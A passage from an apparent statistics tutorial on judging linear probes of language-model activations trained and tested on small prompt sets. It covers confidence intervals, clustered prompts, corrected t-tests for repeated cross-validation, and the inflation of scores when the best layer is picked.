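If the test prompts are independent and nothing has leaked, the p-value for 18 correct out of 20 is 0.0002, so guessing is a poor explanation for the score. Most readers also want to know how accurate the probe is, which a confidence interval shows better. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true accuracy in at least 95% of repeated experiments, or about 95%, depending on the method.

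The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, contains every true accuracy that the observed score doesn't rule out in either direction at the 2.5% level. For a perfect score, the upper end is 100%. A probe with true accuracy *a* gets 20 of 20 right with probability a^20, which equals 0.025 when *a* is about 0.83, so the lower end is about 83%. Although the p-value for this result prints as 0.0000, the result is compatible with a probe that gets about one prompt in six wrong.

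If a probe classifies 18 of 20 held-out examples correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. The test therefore can't distinguish a probe with a true accuracy of 70%, which might be useless as a monitor, from one with 98%, which might be excellent.

Many papers instead use the normal interval, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is unreliable with small test sets. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of a 20-question benchmark on which some intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width. The width is zero whenever a model answers every question correctly, because the estimated standard error is then zero. In the paper's simulations, the normal interval was still too narrow with 100 questions, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

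They prefer an interval that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. For each possible true accuracy, it asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this true accuracy would imply. With an observed accuracy of p̂ and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
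| Normal interval | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 70% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |

The exact interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average, although it can fall somewhat short for particular accuracies. With 20 prompts, the two intervals differ by only a percentage point or two at each end, so choosing between them matters much less than avoiding the normal interval. SciPy's *binomtest* function calculates both.

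Recent work on small evaluations mostly recommends the Wilson interval or a close relative. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations with 15 to 100 examples and recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no score. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 examples because almost all versions were overconfident. On a perfect score, a simple bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, because resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 examples, so the running example's test set is only just large enough. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the similar Agresti–Coull interval for independent texts, which gives 69% to 98% for 18 correct out of 20.

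### When 20 prompts are worth five

None of these intervals is valid if the test prompts succeed or fail together. In the earlier example of five templates whose four wordings always succeed or fail together, a perfect score had a p-value of 0.03. The exact interval for those five successes in five trials runs from 48% to 100%. (It includes 50% even though p is below 0.05, because the interval allows for errors in both directions and the p-value only for one.)

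Real templates are rarely so extreme. In survey statistics, the design effect measures how much a sample loses when its members come in groups. With *m* prompts per template, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give equally precise results. If ρ = 1, the design effect is 4 and the 20 prompts are worth five. If ρ = 0, they are worth all 20.

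Qiu estimated ρ for language models on two benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic, it was about 0.74 for variants of the same maths template. With that ρ, the 20 prompts in the running example would provide about as much information as six independent prompts, and the Wilson interval for a 90% score would run from about 51% to 99%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.04 for tasks from the same project. With that ρ, the 20 prompts would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. There is no general rule for deciding which case applies to a probing experiment, but rewordings of one template are clearly more like the maths variants.

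Qiu also measured what happens when researchers ignore the grouping. The score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between random draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other questions, raised that figure to between 93% and 98% for the grouped samples.

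A common alternative is the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within groups to the usual formula. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) used it for 600 test requests generated from 60 originals. *evalci* (2026), citing earlier work by Miller, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

But clustered standard errors need many groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50. If the probe gets all five templates right, the clustered standard error is zero, just like the ordinary one. Resampling whole templates also needs many groups. In Qiu's experiments, intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On the programming benchmark, they contained it 53% of the time with two projects and 0% with one.

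Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. A researcher with five templates could use such a model or count each template as one trial. Writing 20 unrelated prompts would be better than either, and for most properties it isn't much more work.

### What score beats chance?

On a balanced test set of 20 independent prompts, a probe must classify at least 15 correctly (p = 0.021) to be significant at the 5% level, so 70% accuracy (14 correct) is not significantly better than guessing.

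In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) addressed neuroscientists, who often treated any two-class accuracy above 50% as a sign that a classifier had found a real pattern. They generated 100 datasets of random noise, randomly assigned the samples to two or four classes, and trained three common types of classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. The sample size ranged from 24 to 500. With fewer than 100 samples, some classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two classes, where chance is 50%, and 50% on four, where chance is 25%.

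They also tried real brain recordings from eight people, taken before each person saw a stimulus, when the brain could not yet contain information about it. Small samples again gave accuracies far above chance.

Combrisson and Jerbi provide a table of accuracy thresholds based on the binomial distribution. For two classes and p < 0.05, the threshold is 70% with 20 samples, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 and 56% with 200. They describe these as the minimum accuracy for significance, but a score has to be higher than the threshold, since exactly 70% with 20 samples gives a p-value of 0.058. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* applies the rule correctly, requiring an accuracy above 56% for 200 trials.

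These thresholds are exact for a held-out test set with independent prompts. Combrisson and Jerbi applied them to cross-validated scores, where the predictions aren't independent. On their noise data, permutation tests gave similar but slightly stricter thresholds. They also cite work in which the binomial formula was clearly wrong for cross-validation with fewer than 100 samples, so a permutation test is safer in that case.

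### What a small test misses, and what it exaggerates

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a real effect exists. If a probe's true accuracy is 70%, it has about a 42% chance of getting the 15 or more correct answers out of 20 needed for significance. The test would therefore miss such a probe more than half the time, so a non-significant result from 20 prompts is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property.

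| Test prompts | Correct answers needed for p < 0.05 | Power if true accuracy is 60% | Power if true accuracy is 70% | Exact 95% interval if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 68% to 99% |
| 40 | 26 | 32% | 81% | 76% to 97% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 99% | 82% to 95% |

Low power also distorts the results that are significant. With 20 prompts, no score below 75% can be significant, so every significant result for a probe with a true accuracy of 70% is an overestimate. Those significant scores average about 80%, and those of a probe with a true accuracy of 60% average about 78%. If researchers publish only significant results, readers can hardly tell these two probes apart, and both look much better than they are. With 40 prompts, the average significant score of the 70% probe drops to 72.5%. A probe with a true accuracy of 90% is barely affected even with 20 prompts,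 because its score is almost always significant.

Varoquaux found signs of this in published brain-imaging research. He combined several reviews with his own search, which gave him 642 studies with a median of 89 samples. Overall, studies with small samples reported higher accuracy than those with large ones. Selective publication could explain this, but so could differences in the data, since larger studies tend to include more varied patients and scanners, which makes prediction harder. He mentions both explanations, but his comparison can't separate them.

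He also estimated how far a cross-validated accuracy typically lies from the true one. In his simulations, a linear classifier learned to separate two overlapping classes, and he checked its cross-validated score against its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Together with results from real brain scans, they led him to these rough margins, which about one score in ten would exceed:

| Total samples | Margin of error |
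|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

For 100 samples, the binomial distribution alone would give a margin of error of about ±7 points. The real margin is larger because the classifier also depends on which samples it was trained on, and because samples in brain imaging are often related. Probing experiments with 100 prompts probably have similar margins, and larger ones if the prompts share templates.

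Keeping 80 of the 100 prompts for training leaves 20 held out, which give an even less precise estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 75%, the binomial distribution puts the middle 90% of scores between 60% and 90%, a margin of ±15 points under ideal conditions.

Varoquaux's example from a public competition shows the same thing without simulation. Contestants tried to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans of 144 people, and the organisers scored each method on two separate test sets of 30 and 28 people. The two scores for the same method often differed by as much as 15 points. Varoquaux suggests halving this difference to get the margin for a single score. If the two errors are independent, dividing by √2 is more accurate and gives about 11 points.

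The number of test prompts should depend on what the researcher wants to claim. About 40 independent prompts are usually enough to show that a probe with 70% accuracy beats guessing. Measuring accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 140 prompts if the true accuracy is 90%, and about 320 if it is 70%.

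## Repeated cross-validation and why more repeats are not more data

A researcher with only 100 prompts can't set aside a large test set, but can use five-fold cross-validation to test on all 100. The score still depends on how the prompts are split into folds, so many researchers repeat the procedure with new random splits and average the results.

Repeating cross-validation makes the average score more stable, but it also produces hundreds of scores from the same 100 prompts. A t-test that treats those scores as independent can return p = 0.0000 for a probe whose true accuracy is at chance.

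### What cross-validation estimates

In the running example, five-fold cross-validation trains five probes, and the researcher will probably use none of them. Their average score estimates the average accuracy of the training procedure if it were repeated on new sets of prompts and each resulting probe were tested on further prompts. Each of the five probes is trained on only 80 prompts, so the score estimates the accuracy of probes trained on 80, which is usually a little lower than that of probes trained on all 100.

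Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation score gives no information about the particular model a researcher has fitted beyond what the inputs already provide. Suppose two researchers have the same inputs but independent random noise in their labels. The second researcher's score would be as good an estimate of the error of the first researcher's model as the first researcher's own score.

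Their proof doesn't cover logistic regression or penalties on the weights, which most probes use. In simulations of both, the cross-validation estimate did follow the fitted model's own error, but only weakly.

This is a problem when the claim is about one probe, such as "This probe will catch most deceptive answers", because cross-validation is a poor way to support such a claim. An average over training sets is the right quantity for a claim about what probes can do in general, such as "The activations contain information about deception".

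### What repeating removes

A cross-validated score varies for two reasons. The researcher could have collected a different 100 prompts, and could have divided the same 100 differently. Averaging over *R* repeats reduces only the variation that comes from the division:

variance of the average = (variance due to the prompts) + (variance due to the division) / R

Suppose the choice of prompts contributes a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the division into folds contributes 3. A single run of five-fold cross-validation then has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Averaging over 20 repeats lowers it to 5.04, and averaging over 200 lowers it to 5.004. The first 20 repeats are worth running, but the next 180 reduce the standard deviation by only about 0.04 points.

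The standard deviation *across repeats* would be 3 points here, and dividing it by √200 gives a standard error of 0.2 points. The 95% margin for a new set of prompts would be about ±10 points, so a paper that reported an accuracy of 53% ± 0.2 might mislead readers into expecting nearly the same result on new prompts. If a probe got the same 53 prompts right in every repeat, the standard deviation across repeats would be zero, but the evidence would still come from 100 prompts.

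### Why fold scores are correlated

Within one run of five-fold cross-validation, any two probes share 60 of their 80 training prompts. If some of those 60 prompts are misleading, both probes will be less accurate. Each prompt also helps train four probes and test the fifth.

Folds from different repeats overlap more than folds from the same repeat. On average, two folds from different repeats share four of their 20 test prompts, and the probes trained for them share 64 training prompts. After 200 repeats, the researcher has 20,000 test answers, but they cover the same 100 prompts 200 times each.

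For a single run, the effect of these correlations on the average depends on three numbers. Code each answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let a₁ be the variance of one answer, a₂ the covariance between two answers in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two answers in different folds. With 100 prompts and five folds,

variance of the average = (a₁ + 19a₂ + 80a₃) / 100

The usual standard error assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero. But a₃ has a weight of 80, so even a correlation of 0.01 between answers in different folds would increase the variance by 80%.

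Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator based on one run of k-fold cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of the data. Estimating the three numbers from the data and putting them into the formula therefore can't work in general.

We can see why by trying to build one from squares and products of the answers. Let μ be the expected accuracy. On average:

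- the square of an answer is a₁ + μ²
- the product of two answers in the same fold is a₂ + μ²
- the product of two answers in different folds is a₃ + μ²

To get the variance, these need weights of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The weights add up to 1, so the result is too large by μ². The researcher can't subtract μ² because there is no separate estimate of it. Squaring the average score doesn't help, since the expected value of the square is μ² plus the variance we want to find.

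Researchers can still estimate the uncertainty by adding an assumption about the correlations, or by changing the procedure so that it provides more information than an ordinary run.

### A t-test that improves with every repeat

Suppose the cross-validated accuracy in the running example is 0.53, with a standard deviation across folds of 0.11. That spread is unremarkable, because the fraction of heads in 20 coin tosses also has a standard deviation of 0.11. If the result came from 53 correct answers in 100 independent trials, the one-sided coin-toss p-value would be 0.31.

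An ordinary t-test divides the distance from chance by the standard error, which is the standard deviation over the square root of the number of scores. With one run of five folds, that gives

t = (0.53 − 0.50) / (0.11 / √5) = 0.6

With 20 repeats there are 100 scores, so the same calculation divides 0.11 by 10 and gives t = 2.7. With 200 repeats there are 1,000 scores, and t = 8.6. The mean, the standard deviation and the prompts haven't changed.

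| | 20 repeats (100 scores) | 200 repeats (1,000 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| Ordinary t | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Ordinary two-sided p-value | 0.008 | 2.5 × 10^−17, printed as 0.0000 |
| Corrected standard error | 5.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Corrected t | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Corrected two-sided p-value | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The researcher can make the ordinary p-value as small as they like by running more repeats, as long as the average accuracy isn't exactly 50%. The corrected rows use a formula from *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 2003).

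### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

The correction starts from *J* scores that all have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with each other. Their average has the variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

As *J* grows, the second term vanishes but ρσ² remains, so there is a limit to what more scores can achieve.

Correlation also makes the scores look less variable than they are. Because they tend to rise and fall together, the sample variance s² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the true variance of the average by this amount shows what s² has to be multiplied by:

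1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

An ordinary t-test uses 1/J and leaves out the rest.

The remaining problem is that ρ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with a guess based on a simplifying assumption: whether a probe gets a prompt right depends on the prompt and the size of the training set, but not on which prompts are in the training set. Two scores are then correlated only because some test prompts occur in both. With random splits, the expected share of common test prompts is n_test/(n_test + n_train), which is 20/100 in the running example. Using this as ρ turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n_test/n_train, so the corrected variance is

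(1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²

With 100 scores, the squared standard error is (0.01 + 0.25) × 0.11², which gives a standard error of 0.056. With 1,000 scores, the first term drops to 0.001 but the 0.25 does not change, so more repeats cannot bring the standard error below 0.055.

The average accuracy would have to be about 59% to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. This is close to the threshold of 59 correct answers for 100 independent test prompts.

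If the assumed correlation is right, the ordinary t-test with a two-sided cut-off of 0.05 would give a false positive about 70% of the time with 20 repeats and 90% of the time with 200.

In the conference version of the paper, Nadeau and Bengio tested the method on real data. They drew 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000, repeated this 500 times, and ran several significance tests on each sample. They used a cut-off of 0.1, so a correct test should have rejected a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected t-test on repeated splits had what they call a "ridiculously high" false-positive rate, while the corrected test's rate was at most barely above 10%. Using more than 15 splits hardly improved the test's ability to detect a real difference.

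### How far the correction applies to repeated k-fold

Nadeau and Bengio derived the formula for independent random splits. In repeated k-fold cross-validation, the five test folds within a repeat never overlap, so their scores are less correlated than the formula assumes. Only test folds from different repeats overlap in the way the formula assumes.

Under the same simplifying assumption, the corrected variance for five-fold cross-validation is on average more than twice what it should be with a single run, about 5% too large with 20 repeats, and less than 1% too large with 200. The formula is therefore overly cautious for a single run but a good approximation for many repeats.

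Weka, a long-established machine-learning toolkit, already uses it this way. Its *PairedCorrectedTTester* takes a run number and a fold number for each score, which is how repeated k-fold results are organised. The test compares two classifiers, but the same formula works for comparing one classifier with a fixed chance level.

A more serious weakness of the corrected t-test is its assumption that the choice of training prompts doesn't matter. A probe with 4,096 weights and 80 training prompts can change a lot when some of the prompts change. Because all the training sets are drawn from the same 100 prompts, the scores may be correlated for reasons other than shared test prompts, which would make the true ρ higher than 0.2. The corrected t-test would then still give too many false positives, though far fewer than the ordinary one.

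Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious method. It repeatedly divides the data into two halves, runs the train-test splits separately within each half, and estimates the variance from the difference between the results. With 100 prompts, each probe would have fewer than 50 training examples. Bates and colleagues consider such estimates much too conservative because the training sets are so small.

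### Why the score can fall below 50%

Cross-validation can also score below chance on balanced data with no signal, and repeating it doesn't necessarily bring the score back to 50%. The mechanism that gives 0% accuracy in leave-one-out cross-validation is weaker with five folds, but still noticeable. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 50 positive and 50 negative prompts into five equal folds. If one fold contains 12 positive and 8 negative prompts, the training set has 38 positive and 42 negative ones. A classifier that always chooses the more common training class will predict "negative" and get 8 of 20 right. Over many random splits, its average accuracy would be about 42%.

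Stratified folds, with ten prompts from each class, solve this problem but leave a subtler one. Suppose a probe uses just one number from the activations, and this number has the same average in both classes over all 100 prompts. If the positive prompts in the training set average 0.1 higher than the negative ones, the positive prompts in the test fold must average 0.4 lower than the negative ones, because the overall averages are equal and the test fold is a quarter of the size of the training set. The probe learns that a high number means "positive", so it tends to score below chance on the test fold.

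In a different set of 100 prompts, the two classes might differ by chance in the whole sample. The same difference would then tend to appear in both the training and test folds, and the score would be above 50%. With stratified folds, scores average out to 50% over many datasets but not over many divisions of one dataset, so 200 repeats may settle at 47% or 53%.

If a probe averaged 47% over 200 repeats, an ordinary t-test would give t = −8.6, making the probe appear significantly worse than guessing. With Nadeau and Bengio's correction, t would be −0.54, which is not significant.

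### T-tests across runs in the grammaticality study

Li and Kim's July 2026 study of grammaticality uses much more data than the running example, but its t-tests raise the same issue. Its probes had to pass Welch's t-test over 100 runs and beat shuffled labels by five percentage points.

The meaning of the t-test depends on what changed between runs. In the first experiment, Li and Kim drew 1,600 training sentences per run from a collection of 4,066, so two training sets shared about 630 sentences on average. They scored every probe on all 2,000 sentences in each test dataset, so the test sentences were the same in all 100 runs. The spread of the scores therefore doesn't measure how accuracy would vary with other test sentences.

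When they trained and tested on the same dataset, each run used 1,600 of the dataset's 2,000 sentences for training and the other 400 for testing, the same ratio as in the running example. With 100 runs, Nadeau and Bengio's correction would make the standard error of the average about five times larger.

The t-test does protect against unstable probes, whose accuracy varies so much from one training sample to the next that a few lucky runs could produce a gap between the averages. But with 100 runs on each side, only extreme instability would make a five-point gap non-significant. Accuracy would have to vary by about 18 points from run to run to keep the gap from reaching p < 0.05, or by about 10 points under the strictest correction for 67 tests.

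The five-point margin protects against gaps that are real but tiny, or that come from quirks of the sentences. Extra runs can't turn a one-point gap into a five-point gap, so the margin is the more valuable condition here.

Li and Kim later report that no model shows sensitivity to grammaticality just before the word that reveals the error. They had set the margin above every difference they saw at that position, so this result largely follows from that choice and adds little independent support.

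A probe can meet both conditions and still get a high p-value from a permutation test. Suppose the real probes average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the shuffled ones average 50% with a standard deviation of 10. The margin is ten points and Welch's t is 9.8, so the probe passes easily. But if the shuffled scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them are above 60%. A permutation test would give a p-value of about 0.16, because it compares the real score with individual shuffled scores instead of with their average.

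The five-point margin also can't be carried over to a smaller study. Five points above chance is about 4.5 standard errors with 2,000 independent test sentences but only one with 100 test prompts, where a probe guessing at random would get at least 55 right about 18% of the time.

The margin also depends on the baseline. Li and Kim's classes were balanced, so shuffled labels and guessing both give about 50%. The classes in Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) were unequal. They trained probes on one language model's activations to predict whether it would solve a reasoning problem, then applied them to other models. The probes averaged 66%, compared with 55% for shuffled labels, which would satisfy a five-point margin. But always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, only about three points less than the probes.

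### Other ways to test a cross-validated score

The most direct alternative to a t-test is a permutation test on the whole cross-validated score. The researcher treats the average of, say, 20 repeats of five-fold cross-validation as a single test statistic, and reruns all 20 repeats each time the labels are shuffled.

The shuffled averages come from the same overlapping training sets and reused test prompts as the real one, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate the correlation. More repeats make the real and shuffled averages more stable, but they don't make the p-value shrink towards zero. If the shuffled averages had a standard deviation of five or six points, about three in ten would reach 53%, and p would be about 0.3 whether there were 20 repeats or 200.

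A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles requires training 100,000 probes at one layer, or a million with 200 repeats. Researchers can save time by using fewer repeats, as long as they use the same number for the real and shuffled labels. The test doesn't give a confidence interval, because it only describes what happens when labels and activations are unrelated.

For an interval, Bates and colleagues changed the cross-validation procedure so that it measures its own error. In the running example, it would work like this:

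1. Divide the 100 prompts into five folds and set one aside.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other 80 prompts to get an estimated error rate.
3. Train a probe on all 80, measure its error rate on the 20 prompts set aside, and square the difference between the two error rates.
4. Estimate how much of that squared difference comes from having only 20 test prompts. This is the variance of the 20 errors divided by 20.
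5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions, then subtract the average from step 4 from the average in step 3.

The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root serves as the standard error. Bates and colleagues also scale the result slightly to allow for the smaller training sets. They call this nested cross-validation, though researchers also use that name for a procedure with a different purpose, choosing a probe's settings. With 200 random divisions, the running example would need 5,000 probes, far fewer than the permutation test requires.

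This method uses the repeats legitimately, to help estimate the uncertainty rather than as new data. It also limits the standard error to a plausible range, between the values for 100 and 20 independent prompts. For an accuracy of 53%, that range is 5.0 to 11.2 points, so the result is at most 0.6 standard errors above chance.

Bates and colleagues tested the method on simulated data similar in size to the running example. The table shows how often the intervals missed the fitted model's true error rate, which should happen 10% of the time. Widths are relative to the ordinary cross-validation interval.

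| Simulated data | Ordinary cross-validation | Bates and colleagues' method | One 80/20 split, then retraining on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, 20 numbers each, weaker signal | 18% missed | 8% missed, 1.23 times as wide | 13% missed, 2.23 times as wide |
| 100 examples, 20 numbers each, stronger signal | 14% missed | 5% missed, 1.47 times as wide | 20% missed, 2.25 times as wide |
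| 90 examples, 1,000 independent numbers each | 28% missed | 13% missed, 1.53 times as wide | 16% missed, 2.24 times as wide |
| 90 examples, 1,000 correlated numbers each | 30% missed | 13% missed, 1.80 times as wide | 19% missed, 2.25 times as wide |

The last two rows are closest to a probing experiment, since each example has far more numbers than there are examples. In those rows, ordinary intervals missed about three times as often as they should, even though each came from a single run. In a similar simulation, the variance of the cross-validated score was 2.65 times the usual estimate. Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes that this kind of error doesn't occur, because it ignores the effect of shared training examples.

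Bates and colleagues' interval still missed slightly too often in those rows, so its coverage isn't guaranteed. It is meant to cover the error of the model fitted to all the data, although cross-validation estimates the average error more precisely. They chose this target because they could derive an estimate for it, and their intervals covered the average error about equally well.

They also discuss an interval by Bayle and colleagues for a narrower target, the average accuracy of the probes trained during cross-validation. Its mathematical justification requires that small changes to the training data barely affect the probe, which is doubtful with 80 prompts and 4,096 numbers.

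### When to hold out prompts at n = 100

With 100 prompts, cross-validation is usually better than a held-out split for showing that activations contain some information about a property, because it tests the probe on all 100 prompts instead of 20. Even after Bates and colleagues widened their cross-validation intervals to allow for correlation, the intervals were only 55% to 80% as wide as those from an 80/20 split. A permutation test on the cross-validated score is the safest way to get a p-value, and it is reasonable to report their interval with it.

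A held-out set is preferable when the result has to apply to one particular probe. Someone who wants to use a probe as a monitor needs to know whether that set of weights works, and testing it on 20 independent prompts gives an interval that is wide but easy to justify. The researcher then has to keep the probe that was tested. The table's high miss rates for the 80/20 split come from applying the result to a model retrained on all the data. Bates and colleagues found that the intervals for classification were fairly accurate when the model was not retrained.

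An untouched test set is also better when the researcher has made many choices, such as rewording prompts or trying different kinds of probes, and can't rerun all of them automatically inside each fold. Cross-validation can only account for choices that are part of the procedure it repeats, and it is hard to include an idea the researcher had after looking at all 100 prompts.

A held-out test is valid only if the researcher fixes the split before seeing any scores. In 20 repeats of five-fold cross-validation, a probe that guesses with an average accuracy of 50% would get at least 15 of 20 prompts right in about two of the 100 folds. A researcher who picked one of those folds afterwards and called it the held-out set could report a significant result.

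The researcher can often avoid the trade-off by using all 100 prompts for training and cross-validation, then writing or collecting another 40 to 100 independent prompts and testing the final probe on them once. Running 180 extra repeats takes less effort than writing 40 new prompts, but only the new prompts add information about how the probe will perform on unseen text.

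## Searching over layers, token positions and probe settings

Most researchers train a probe at every layer and report the best one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, trained 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets. For each training dataset, it kept the probe that scored highest on a single evaluation set. Even if every score in such a search comes from unseen examples, the highest score is probably inflated, which makes its p-value too low.

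### Why the best of 32 scores is too high

A layer's test score is the probe's true accuracy plus or minus some luck. For a layer chosen in advance, the luck averages to zero. Picking the highest of 32 scores favours layers that were lucky, so the chosen score is, on average, higher than the probe's true accuracy.

Suppose no layer in the running example contains information about the property, so all 32 probes make random predictions. The table shows how often the best of them reaches a given score on the 20 test prompts. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the last column shows what would happen if the 32 layers behaved like only eight independent ones.

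| Correct answers out of 20 | One layer | Best of 32 independent layers | Best of 8 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 5.8% | 85% | 38% |
| 15 or more | 2.1% | 49% | 15% |
| 16 or more | 0.6% | 17% | 4.6% |
| 17 or more | 0.13% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 18 or more | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

If the probes on 32 independent layers are all guessing, the best one averages 73% accuracy, and at least one layer reaches p < 0.05 in about half of such experiments. With eight layers, the best probe averages 66%. The running example's score of 18 out of 20 would still be significant after correcting for a search over 32 layers, but its p-value would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.006.

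Picking the best layer also inflates the scores of probes that really work. If every layer had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 32 independent scores on 20 prompts would average about 96%. More test prompts reduce this inflation. With 100 independent prompts instead of 20, the best of 32 guessing probes averages about 60% instead of 73%.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of choosing a layer by its test score in models trained on brain recordings. In 36 comparisons, the layer with the highest test score beat the layer chosen on separate validation data by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case. Luck explains only part of this gap, because the layer chosen on validation data is sometimes really worse. Choosing on test data also guarantees that the "best" layer scores at least as high as the final layer, whereas the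 layer chosen on validation data scored lower than the final layer in 9 of the 36 comparisons.

The difference was much smaller in *Character Information in Language Models*, where Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for facts about a word's spelling. They searched 12 layers with 800 examples per task, and the best layer scored only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than a layer chosen on other folds.

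Larger searches produce larger errors. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) checked 1,024 attention heads, which are components within the layers, in Mistral-7B. At each head, he tested whether the distances between demographic groups match how differently those groups answer real surveys. When he shuffled the groups, the best head still reached an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the demographic attributes. Without shuffling, the best head for groups defined by race and religion had a correlation of 0.45, which fell to between 0.21 and 0.32 when he chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another.

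The selection rule can also change a paper's main comparison. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* measured how much a probe's AUROC drops when medical text changes style. The average drop was 0.095 when each style had its own best layer and 0.080 when one layer was chosen for all styles. It was 0.160 when the layer was chosen only on textbook-style text, which is the relevant figure for someone who has no examples of the new style.

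### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation treats the choice of layer as part of training. In the running example, the researcher might search 32 layers and five penalty strengths, or 160 combinations:

1. Divide the 100 prompts into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 80 prompts into five inner folds. Cross-validate all 160 combinations on them, training on 64 prompts and scoring on 16 each time.
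3. Choose the combination with the highest average inner score.
4. Train a new probe with that combination on all 80 prompts, and score it once on the 20 set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and average the five outer scores.

This takes 4,005 probes. The outer prompts aren't used to choose the layer, so the search doesn't inflate the average. The average is also a single number, so a permutation test that repeats all five steps for every shuffle needs no further correction for layers. With 1,000 shuffles, the test takes about four million probes, so it makes sense to search fewer combinations or use least-squares probes.

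Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used this method to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests. He used 444 programming tasks and 50 random outer splits instead of five folds. Within each training set, he chose among eight layers and five penalties. The average AUROC was 0.881, with a reported margin of ±0.008. That margin is calculated as if the 50 splits were independent, and Nadeau and Bengio's correction would widen it to about ±0.03.

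The AUROC of 0.881 describes the whole procedure, not one layer. Layer 30 won in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, and every other candidate won at least twice. Writing "layer 30 predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.881" in an abstract would attribute the score to a layer that lost in most of the splits.

Nested cross-validation covers only the choices inside its loop. It can include the layer, token position, penalty and preprocessing, but it usually misses these:

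- **Prompt wording.** A researcher who rewrites the prompts after seeing a weak score has used all 100 to make that decision.
- **Label definition.** Moving the line between "deceptive" and "evasive" changes which prompts are positive, and one definition may suit the probe better by chance.
- **Exclusions.** Dropping "ambiguous" prompts after looking at the mistakes raises the score in every fold.
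- **The list of candidates.** Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36, a decision he made outside the loop on the basis of earlier research.
- **The layer in the abstract.** If the inner loop chooses only the penalty, the best layer's score is still the highest of many.

Jalal-Kamali's probes are an example of the last case. The penalty was tuned in the inner loop, but the reported peak of 0.866 is the best of 20 layers. The bias from picking the best layer is probably small, because all 11 layers from 36 onward scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

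*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) offers some evidence that nested cross-validation can be unnecessary. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested for one model and 0.026 lower for another. But the inner search the paper describes varied only the number of dimensions the probe used, so these figures are only weak evidence about searches over layers.

### Holm's method and the false discovery rate

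A researcher who wants to report every layer needs to correct the p-values. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each by the number of layers, limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and passes at least as many layers:

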